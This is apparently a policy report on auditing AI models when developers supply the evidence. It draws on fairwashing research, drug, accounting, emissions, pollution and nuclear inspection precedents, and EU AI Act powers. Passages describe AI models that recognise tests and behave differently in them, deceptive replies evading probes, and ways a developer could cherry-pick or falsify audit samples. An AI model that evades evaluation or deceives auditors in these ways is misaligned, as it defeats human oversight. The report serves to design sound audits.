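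Fresh data do not expose every kind of fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied companies that explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. They built simple models that were less than half as unfair as the originals yet agreed with them on more than 81% of cases in the reoffending data and at least 90% in three other datasets. Agreement was about as high for people whose records were not used to build the explanation, so an auditor who checked only agreement would have found nothing wrong.

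### What a supervisor with the full dataset can detect

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting in which the inspecting side has much more information. A company sends a sample to an auditor, and a supervisory authority with the company's full dataset then checks whether the sample is representative. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable outcomes in the worse-treated group divided by the rate in the better-treated group. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

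The researchers tried several ways to raise the ratio by reweighting, replacing or altering records. The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached while passing all seven of the authority's distribution tests. The full dataset had 5,000 records for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
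|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could pass the 0.8 rule undetected on three of the seven datasets. On two of these, income and travel time, the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, so small changes were enough. In the third, the fraud data, only about 1% of outcomes were positive, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20. Moving a few of these changes the ratio a lot but the overall distribution very little. Auditors testing for deception may face the same difficulty, because deceptive replies can be rare in ordinary use.

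Larger samples consistently left less room for manipulation. Using several kinds of test also helped, since some methods that kept the Wasserstein distance small failed tests based on another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lafargue and colleagues also reran the 2019 method on the Adult data. The method still reduced the approval gap from 18 points to 7, but only five of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests. Unlike the auditor in the 2019 experiments, this authority knew the model's decisions for the whole population, so it could also calculate the ratio for everyone and ignore the sample.

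The company in these experiments could draw up to 100 samples in each setting and keep the best one that passed. Even if a biased sample has only a 5% chance of passing, a company that draws 100 independent samples and can run the test itself has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes. It can do this only if it knows the test and has the reference data, so the auditor has good reason to keep both private.

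### Private reference data and altered answers

A company can also send an unbiased sample but falsify the model's answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who checks for this with labelled data. If the answers disagree with the labels more often than the model's real answers plausibly would, the auditor concludes that the company has falsified them.

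This check provably always fails if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible and some plausible model would also look fair, because the company can give that model's answers. Keeping the labelled data private helps, but how much depends on the task. In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the number of queries was increased from 100 to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero only for recognising whether a person was smiling, an easy task on which honest models differ little in accuracy. On the harder tasks, the auditor had to tolerate more errors, and some unfairness remained hidden however many queries it made.

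Another defence is to include canaries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, if a company alters m of n answers and cannot recognise any of the k canaries, the probability of catching it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If 400 questions are split evenly between two groups, the company can hide a one-percentage-point difference by altering two answers. Twenty canaries would detect this only about 10% of the time. If the company had to alter 40 answers, the canaries would detect it 88% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which the company answers a much larger set of questions without learning which ones the auditor will use, so it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

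They also cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators would then have seen few scams even if many remained under other search terms.

### How far this applies to language-model probes

None of these experiments tested a dataset for a language-model probe. Nearly all the models sorted people or images into two classes, and the researchers measured fairness. The closest evidence comes from Lafargue and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, which used both raw pixels and embeddings (lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image). The true disparate impact ratio was about 0.35. With 10% samples, the company could usually reach a ratio of 0.95 or more undetected, but with 20% samples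 it could not reach 0.7. The researchers suggested a similar test for text but did not try it.

Some of the reasoning should still apply to language models. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, much as the lender in the second version of the 2019 experiment could make different decisions about similar applicants. A developer could therefore send a representative set of prompts and choose, for each one, a reply that the probe classifies correctly. A test that compared only the prompts would not detect this selection. Comparing embeddings of the replies might not help either, because embeddings may reflect a reply's topic and style more than whether it is deceptive.

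Private labelled data may also be less useful for checking datasets about deception than datasets for recognising smiles. Researchers disagree about which replies count as lies, so an auditor would have to tolerate many disagreements over labels before concluding that anyone had manipulated the data.

The most informative test is often to compare the probe's catch rate on the developer's data with its catch rate on independent data. Suppose a probe catches 90 of the developer's 100 deceptive replies but only 33 of 50 that the auditor obtained elsewhere. If both sets came from the same population, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. This comparison would reveal the problem even if the two sets matched perfectly in topic, length and kind of lie. But it requires independent examples and access to the model's activations or the probe's scores. An auditor who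 has enough of both can estimate the catch rate without the developer's sample.

Even without a reference sample, an auditor who knows how many deceptive replies exist can limit the bias by asking for most of them. Suppose the developer has 150 deceptive replies, of which the probe would catch 99. If the auditor asks for 100, the developer can send 90 that the probe catches and 10 that it misses, for a catch rate of 90%. If the auditor asks for 140, the probe can catch at most 99 of them, or 71%, which is close to the true rate of 66%. The auditor has to confirm that only 150 exist.

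### A test procedure and the meaning of a pass

1. Ask the developer to describe the population, state how many examples it contains and explain how it chose the sample. Request as large a share of the population as possible.
2. Obtain a reference sample that the developer did not select, and keep it private. Drawing the audit sample at random from the full population is better still, because it removes the developer's choice. If the developer supplied the reference, record the test as a check of consistency only.
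3. Before opening the supplied data, list the features to compare. For a deception probe, these should include the kind of deception, the source, the format and the length of both prompts and replies. Add the probe's scores if they are available. Fix the tests and the correction for running several of them.
4. Calculate the smallest difference that the tests could reliably detect. If a smaller one could change the audit's conclusion, request more data before going further.
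5. Run the tests. For a distance that covers many features, pool the two sets, shuffle them into new sets of the original sizes 1,000 times and recalculate the distance each time. The supplied sample is suspect if its actual distance from the reference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, or a higher share if the auditor is correcting for several tests.
6. If the sample fails, ask how the developer selected it and request the examples it left out. Do not reveal which test it failed, and record every replacement sample, because a developer with unlimited attempts will eventually pass.

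A dataset can fail the test even if the developer is honest. For example, a developer that removed conversations containing personal details may also have removed most of the long ones.

A pass means only that the tests found no significant difference in the features they compared. The sample may still be biased in other features, or by less than the tests could detect. If the reference and the supplied sample both come from public collections of instructed lies, they may match closely even though both omit concealment. The labels in both may be wrong in the same way. When the sample is small or the developer supplied the reference, even a badly biased sample may pass, so a pass adds little to the developer's own assurance.

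## How other inspection regimes handle samples supplied by the inspected party

Inspectors of drugs, company accounts, cars, factories and nuclear plants have long depended on samples and records from the organisations they inspect. When this failed, regulators usually changed who chose the sample, who kept it or whom the inspectors contacted, rather than relying on better statistical tests of what the organisation sent.

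### Generic drugs

The maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it in much the same way as the brand-name original. The maker often hires a laboratory to give both products to volunteers and compare the results. In the 1980s, a dishonest maker could guarantee a match by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug twice, once disguised as the generic.

Two US companies, Vitarine and Bolar, did this with Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug made by SmithKline. Vitarine put SmithKline's product inside its own capsules. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a Vitarine executive substituted six brand-name drugs in all, and a court fined the company $2 million. Bolar sold $140 million of its version of Dyazide in two and a half years before a recall in February 1990.

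PharmaKinetics, the laboratory that tested Bolar's drug, had kept some of the capsules, but this did not stop Bolar from replacing them. Pink Sheet's *Pharmakinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* recounts the events from the court's statement of facts. On 23 June 1989, after hearing about Vitarine, the laboratory's chief scientist examined the capsules and saw that their colour was closer to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's. Four days later, two Bolar officials visited and asked to replace them. He refused repeatedly, but gave in when the officials threatened to withdraw future business and leave past work unpaid. One of the officials swapped the capsules on 28 June, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators collected the replacements on 30 June.

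In an earlier case, in 1982, PharmaKinetics refused to test four batches of tablets from Bolar because they looked like the brand-name drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). Bolar then sent tablets that seemed legitimate, testing went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA found the laboratory's letter about the first tablets only seven years later, during its fraud investigation.

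Inspectors could not rely on documents either. According to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996), Bolar kept a second set of manufacturing records to show FDA inspectors. The company pleaded guilty to 21 violations in 1991 and paid $10 million in fines.

The FDA introduced an interim rule in November 1990 and made it final in April 1993. The requirements are now in sections 320.38 and 320.63 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) explains how they work:

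- The sponsor sends the laboratory enough of both products for the study and for a reserve. It must not separate the reserve itself.
- The laboratory chooses at random which units to test and which to keep. A sponsor that sent single doses for the study and one large bottle for the whole reserve would prevent this, so the FDA does not accept that arrangement.
- The laboratory keeps the reserve in the sponsor's original containers, in a quantity sufficient for five times the standard release tests. It can pay an independent company to store the reserve but cannot return it to the sponsor.
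- The laboratory keeps the reserve for at least five years after approval. If it or the sponsor refuses to hand over the reserve, the FDA can reject the application or withdraw an existing approval.

Drug companies objected that many products would deteriorate in that time. The FDA replied that it mainly wanted to identify the product, which it could still do from the fillers, binders and tracer ingredients. The rule preserves evidence that the sponsor cannot easily reach and that the FDA can later compare with the product on sale, though it does not physically stop a sponsor from sending the wrong drug.

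The rule has gaps, because a sponsor that runs its own study also keeps its own reserve, and a sponsor that hires a laboratory still pays that laboratory. Compliance is also uneven. The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) reports that the agency's inspectors frequently find no reserve at the testing site, in many cases because the site has sent it back to the sponsor. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics do not realise the rule applies to them. The FDA now recommends selecting the reserve before the study begins, because sites that kept what was left over sometimes had too little.

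### Company accounts

A financial auditor works mostly from records that the audited company created. The company also pays the auditor, although at US listed companies a board committee, not management, appoints them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these audits, sets separate rules for using the company's information, drawing samples and contacting outsiders.

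Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Asking staff is not enough on its own. An auditor may also pick out suspicious or unusually large transactions to examine, but this is not sampling, so the auditor cannot project the results to the whole population.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers samples whose results the auditor wants to project to the whole population. Every item in the population must have a chance of selection. If an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, the estimate for the whole list is $60,000. But an auditor can't find what the company left off a list by sampling from it. To look for missing sales, the auditor has to start from another record, such as shipping documents, and check whether each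 shipment appears in the accounts.

For cash held by a bank or other third party, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to get evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source, usually by confirmation. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies, so that the company cannot intercept or alter them. The auditor cannot use an intermediary whose controls the company could override. A form that asks the bank to fill in the balance may give better evidence than one that states a figure and asks the bank whether it is correct.

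Where auditors send a confirmation request matters as much as its form. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, directed its auditors to send one to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020).

The failure at Wirecard, a German payments company, was similar. Wirecard claimed that much of its business passed through partner companies in Asia and that a trustee held the resulting cash in bank accounts. Fortune cites a Financial Times report that between 2016 and 2018 the auditor, EY, relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to verify money at a bank in Singapore. In June 2020, two Philippine banks that were by then supposed to hold the money said Wirecard was not a client. On 22 June, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

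Germany's parliament appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at another firm, to investigate. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* summarises his findings. EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. For the 2018 accounts, it seemed to have checked the revenue from Asia only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. These confirmations came from outside Wirecard, but from parties whose own claims needed checking.

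EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving many parties. Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German arm €500,000 and barred it from certain kinds of audit for two years. The Independent reported that the decision could be appealed. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two others has not finished. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the verdict date.

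Germany responded in 2021 with a law that increased auditors' liability and required listed companies to change auditors at least every ten years. The US standards did not govern Wirecard's German audit, but two recent changes address the same weakness. The current version of AS 2310, which requires direct evidence about cash, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. A new paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic documents, such as screenshots of bank balances, that a company received from outsiders and passed on to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the documents came from and either test whether the company modified them or test its controls over them. This requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

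### Diesel cars

A national authority has to approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it in the European Union. When the Volkswagen scandal broke, manufacturers supplied the test cars and chose and paid the companies that tested them. The laboratory emissions test followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

Volkswagen used this knowledge in its cars' software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to infer that a test was under way. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

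In the Volkswagen emissions case, the sample was genuine. Regulators could have chosen the car at random, kept it locked up and repeated the laboratory test many times, and it would still have passed. The evidence came from changing the test conditions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. According to their May 2014 report, one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the US limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it.

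Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after US regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. To get that admission, the regulators needed both a test that the software had not been designed for and the power to withhold approval.

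The European Union added road tests with portable instruments for new types of car from September 2017. Drivers can vary their speed and route within set limits, so the manufacturer cannot programme the car for one exact driving pattern. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because the portable instruments were less precise. Later rules required approval authorities to check cars that owners had already been driving and let accredited independent laboratories do the same.

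Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, also requires each member state to test vehicles already on the market. Each state must run at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. Manufacturers take part in the initial approval but do not choose which vehicles the authorities test later.

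### Factory pollution in Gujarat

None of these reforms shows by itself how much the inspector's dependence on the company affects the findings, because several things changed at once and there was no comparison group. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that did have one.

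Starting in 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private environmental auditor each year. The auditor visited the plant, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client.

The researchers worked with the pollution board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

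1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever they reported.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random selection of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements. They covered about 20% of the auditors' readings.
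4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system, so they could compare reported pollution with a second reading in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would show compliance.

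Auditors under the new system of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in skill or honesty between auditors do not explain the result.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of a penalty once the pollution board received accurate reports.

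The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how well central payment would work without repeat checks, or repeat checks without central payment. The repeat checks also needed a quantity that a second team could measure soon after the first. In 2015, Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors.

Even a small share of repeat checks can matter. If an auditor falsifies five readings and the second team independently repeats each reading with a probability of 20%, the chance that the team repeats at least one false reading is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For ten false readings, the chance is 89%. The auditor cannot reduce these odds by being careful only with certain readings, as long as nobody reveals in advance which ones the second team will check.

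### Nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Member states fund the agency jointly, so the inspected plant does not pay its inspectors. But the plant's operator knows the equipment, has to keep the material safe and often has to draw the samples.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972 lets inspectors observe whether the operator's sampling procedure produces representative samples, follow the treatment and analysis of those samples, and take duplicates. They can also ask for extra samples and use their own instruments. The agency analyses samples at its own laboratory near Vienna and sends some to approved laboratories in member states. For environmental sampling, inspectors themselves wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up particles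 that are too small to see and hard for an operator to remove completely.

Samples that a country supplies can contradict its own declaration. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis indicated that North Korea had done so several times. After this case and the discovery of an undeclared weapons programme in Iraq, the agency adopted a model protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places and allows wider environmental sampling. The protocol applies only in countries that accept it.

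Delay can make samples less reliable even when inspectors take them themselves. In 2003, the IAEA asked to take environmental samples at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, but Iran did not allow it for months. By then, Iran had substantially renovated the building. The agency warned that the renovation could affect the accuracy of the samples, but they still contained particles of enriched uranium.

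At some nuclear plants, the IAEA uses cameras or measuring instruments that the operator supplies or that both sides share. Before relying on the readings, it has to authenticate them by establishing that they came from the stated instrument and that nobody altered, removed or replaced them. Inspectors can measure a reference source whose value only they know, put tamper-evident seals on the casing, and have the instrument digitally sign each reading. Arms control researchers have suggested a further check for equipment that the host country builds. The host supplies several identical units, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take apart. Because the host doesn't know which unit will be taken apart, it would risk being caught if it tampered with any of them.

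### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on photographs that developers never see, which it calls sequestered data. Developers send NIST a compiled version of their software. NIST runs it on its own computers and sends back accuracy results. It doesn't charge developers, so its income doesn't depend on giving them good scores.

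In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, drawn from government records such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. Few companies could have assembled a comparable collection, and a company that supplied its own photographs could have left out the groups on which its software performed badly.

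Even when the images are private, a developer that submits many versions can learn from the scores which changes help, so NIST has limited how often each developer can submit. A developer can also send a prototype that it does not sell. NIST's results are then accurate for the prototype but may not apply to the product that a police force buys. This resembles the drug sponsors' substitution, except that NIST says openly that it tests whatever developers submit and does not certify products.

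### The regimes compared

The table describes current practice, apart from the Gujarat row, which describes the old system and the experiment.

| Regime | Who draws the sample | Who holds it | Who pays the inspector or tester | How the arrangement failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs (US) | The laboratory, at random from the sponsor's shipment | The laboratory or an independent store | The sponsor | Sponsors sent the brand-name drug, and one swapped the retained capsules | Rules on reserve samples in 1990 and 1993 |
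| Company accounts (US rules; Wirecard was German) | The auditor | The company, with separate records at banks and customers | The company | The auditor accepted documents from Wirecard and its trustee as evidence of cash | Direct evidence from banks; tests for altered documents |
| Cars (EU) | The manufacturer for approval; authorities for later checks | The manufacturer; later, dealers and owners | The manufacturer for approval; public authorities for market checks | Software recognised the test | Road tests and checks on cars in use |
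| Factory pollution (Gujarat) | The auditor, with random repeat checks in the experiment | Nobody, since a second team measures again | The plant; a central fund in the experiment | Auditors reported false readings below the limit | Random assignment of auditors in 2015 |
| Nuclear material | Inspectors, or the operator while inspectors watch | The IAEA and its laboratories | The agency's member states | Declarations did not match what inspectors found | Wider access and sampling from 1997 |
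| Face recognition (US) | NIST, from government photographs | NIST | The US government | A developer can submit software that it does not sell | Limits on submissions; results that apply only to the version tested |

The regimes differ most in who pays the tester or auditor. Drug sponsors and listed companies still pay the people who test or audit them, and regulators have tried to limit the effects of that conflict of interest with rules on custody, direct evidence and penalties. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who appoints and pays the auditor can also make a large difference, at least when someone repeats some of the measurements.

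### Rules that carry over to AI models

AI audits could easily copy the FDA's order of events. The developer first fixes the full set of data to be sampled, such as every transcript its own staff have labelled deceptive, and gives a complete copy to someone outside the company. The auditor draws a random sample only after that. The developer may still have left transcripts out of the set. The outside copy lets another auditor examine the unselected transcripts years later if a new question arises.

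Whoever keeps that copy should not depend on the developer for future work. PharmaKinetics had stored the right capsules but surrendered them because Bolar was a customer. A university, a government institute or a storage company that the developer does not pay would be harder to pressure. The contract can also require the holder to tell whoever commissioned the audit if the developer asks to replace anything. Such a requirement would have exposed the suspicious tablets of 1982 much sooner.

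AI auditors can also use a close equivalent of confirmation. If a contractor labelled the developer's examples, the auditor can ask the contractor directly how many it labelled, under which instructions, and how many it marked as doubtful. As with a blank bank form, the request should leave out the developer's figures. The auditor should also ask for the contractor's own records, because a contractor that merely repeats what the developer told it is in the same position as Wirecard's trustee.

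An accounting rule helps when a developer cannot produce everything the auditor selected. Under AS 2315, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would hold if every missing item were wrong. Suppose an auditor draws 100 deceptive replies at random, the developer cannot find eight of them, and a probe catches 81 of the other 92. The catch rate is 88% if the auditor ignores the missing replies, but 81% if the auditor counts all eight as misses. If the audit requires at least 80%, the missing replies do not affect the conclusion. If it requires 85%, the auditor needs the replies or other evidence before concluding that the probe is good enough. In either case, the auditor should investigate why the replies are missing.

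Random repeat checks would suit the parts of an audit that involve judgement. A second team could relabel a fifth of the examples, recalculate some probe scores from the raw activations and read some of the transcripts the first team summarised. Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy at present because few groups can examine the internals of a leading model, and developers need to vet them for security. With only two or three qualified groups, the developer could maintain good relations with all of them. Central payment does not depend on having many auditors, so governments or an industry fund could introduce it sooner.

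The Kalaye case is a reason to keep the time between request and delivery short, and to record it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing as precedents for giving evaluators employee-like access to AI developers, and includes unannounced visits among the options for timing. An auditor who can query a live log system on the day of the request does not have to wonder whether the records were altered during three weeks of preparation, and is less likely to receive records made specially for inspectors, as Bolar's were.

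Analysis tools supplied by the developer are like instruments supplied by a nuclear plant's operator. The auditor can test them on cases whose answers only the auditor knows, much as an inspector tests an instrument by measuring a private reference source. The arms-control suggestion is easy to follow with software, because the auditor can use one copy of a tool and give an identical copy to a specialist to examine.

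These rules work better when a company faces consequences for refusing to comply. The FDA can reject a drug, and US regulators could withhold approval of Volkswagen's next models. An auditor invited by the developer can usually only report the refusal or leave, unless a law gives the auditor more power.

### Where the analogy fails

A reserve sample of a model is easier to keep than one of tablets, which run out and deteriorate, because a model can be copied exactly. The auditor can calculate a cryptographic hash of the model's file, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters any part of the file. Two matching hashes are much stronger evidence of identity than the colour of a capsule. The fivefold quantity in the FDA's rule is unnecessary for a model because testing does not use up a file.

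A developer that deposits a copy of its model with an independent custodian still has an identical copy on which to rehearse any likely test, whereas a drug sponsor would need new volunteers for each rehearsal. The deposited copy would also be valuable to thieves, so the developer has better reasons than a drug sponsor to object to outside storage. The custodian might therefore have to keep the model on the developer's premises or hold only its hash.

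The hash covers only the file. The same model can behave differently if the developer changes its standing instructions, safety filters or tools, so an auditor has to record these as well. Matching the audited model to the one on sale is harder than for drugs, where the FDA can compare a reserve tablet with one from a pharmacy. Customers of a closed model receive only its replies, so an auditor would need access to the computers that serve those customers to check the file.

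A model's behaviour also depends on the prompt. Tablets from a well-mixed batch are nearly interchangeable, so a modest random sample represents the batch, but a random sample of last month's conversations represents only the prompts users sent that month. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model deceives users in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. The auditor therefore also needs prompts written to provoke the behaviour, but can't use the results to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Financial auditors face the same limit when they pick out suspicious transactions to test.

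Volkswagen's software is the closest parallel, since some AI models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Regulators could list the main conditions that affect a car's emissions, such as speed, temperature, altitude and load, and set a permitted range for each, but nobody has a comparable list for prompts. Road tests were enough to expose Volkswagen because its software responded to a few physical signals. A language model may detect a test from an odd name, an unlikely coincidence or a familiar question, and an auditor cannot be sure of removing every such clue.

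A more basic difference is that misalignment has no agreed measure. Nitrogen oxides have a unit and a legal limit, and two teams with calibrated instruments should get similar readings from the same exhaust. NIST knows which photographs show the same person. In Gujarat, a large gap between an auditor's reading and the repeat measurement was evidence that the auditor's reading was wrong. But two teams may disagree about whether a model lied while playing a medieval physician even if both applied their own definitions correctly.

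An auditor can narrow this difference by writing down a labelling rule before anyone sees the results. Repeat checks can then show whether the labels follow the rule, but not whether the rule captures what the public means by deception. The nearest thing to a reference source for testing a method is a model with a planted behaviour, though that behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

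## What the law lets an auditor demand

A law can make it expensive for a developer to refuse an auditor's request. Laws on AI audits differ in who may audit, what data auditors may obtain, whether they may run their own tests, and what happens to a company that refuses. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest powers to test AI models. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

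### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and for AI systems with particular uses. The European Commission's *Article 92* page covers testing of general-purpose models by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for them. The Office may evaluate a model if it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the developer complies with the Act. It may also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

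The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission require access to the model's weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, along with every level of access that the developer's employees have. Evaluators may also "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with the model, which appears to cover recording activations and adding steering vectors. They could therefore write their own prompts and fit their own probes without any dataset from the developer.

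The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. A developer that could read the test prompts might prepare for later tests, much as Meta reportedly prepared for Japanese regulators' searches of its ad library.

Article 92 covers access to the model. Under Article 91, the Commission can request transcripts, earlier test results and other records, which the developer's staff then search for. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. This gives staff a strong reason to search carefully, but an honest search can still miss records, as Anthropic's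 search for hacking incidents did.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. Only the Commission can use these powers, so a university, a non-profit or an auditor that the developer has hired cannot invoke Article 92 to obtain a model.

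In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation (text on EUR-Lex), which gives the AI Office more powers over many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Inspectors can copy data, question staff and seal records, and the AI Office can order a company to keep its data. With such powers, the FDA could have sealed the capsules that Bolar swapped. But inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco.

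### Notified bodies and platform auditors

Annex VII of the AI Act gives powers to notified bodies, organisations authorised to assess products before companies sell them. These bodies will examine some high-risk AI systems, mainly those that identify people from their faces or other physical traits and those in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will do their own assessments.

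The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes how a notified body can obtain more evidence as an assessment proceeds:

1. It examines the provider's technical documents. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
2. It can require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
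4. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only if the assessment requires them and all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

With full access to the test data, the notified body can draw its own random sample. Access to the model may come too late for interpretability work, which needs the model's activations from the start. To fit a probe, the notified body might first have to show that documents, data and ordinary tests were not enough.

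A provider that needs a certificate cannot legally sell its system in the EU without one, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, but it must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. For some systems, the Digital Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider still pays.

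Providers do not yet have to undergo these assessments. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will generally not cover systems on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits, and the law firm Cooley (2026) names it as a forerunner of the Illinois law. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company hires the auditor, but must give it access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Supplementary rules from 2023 allow auditors to run experiments and other checks on a platform's algorithms. If an auditor could not examine something,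 its report must explain why. A company that obstructs the audit risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These audits cover the platform's duties, such as managing the risks of its recommendation system, so they do not give an auditor a general right to examine a language model.

### The EU's voluntary code

Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The code's safety chapter comes closer than any of the binding laws on hired auditors to describing what an interpretability audit needs.

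A developer that signs the chapter promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its models for systemic risks. Under Appendix 3, the evaluators get whatever access is appropriate, which can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safety measures. They also get relevant training data, test sets and past results. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

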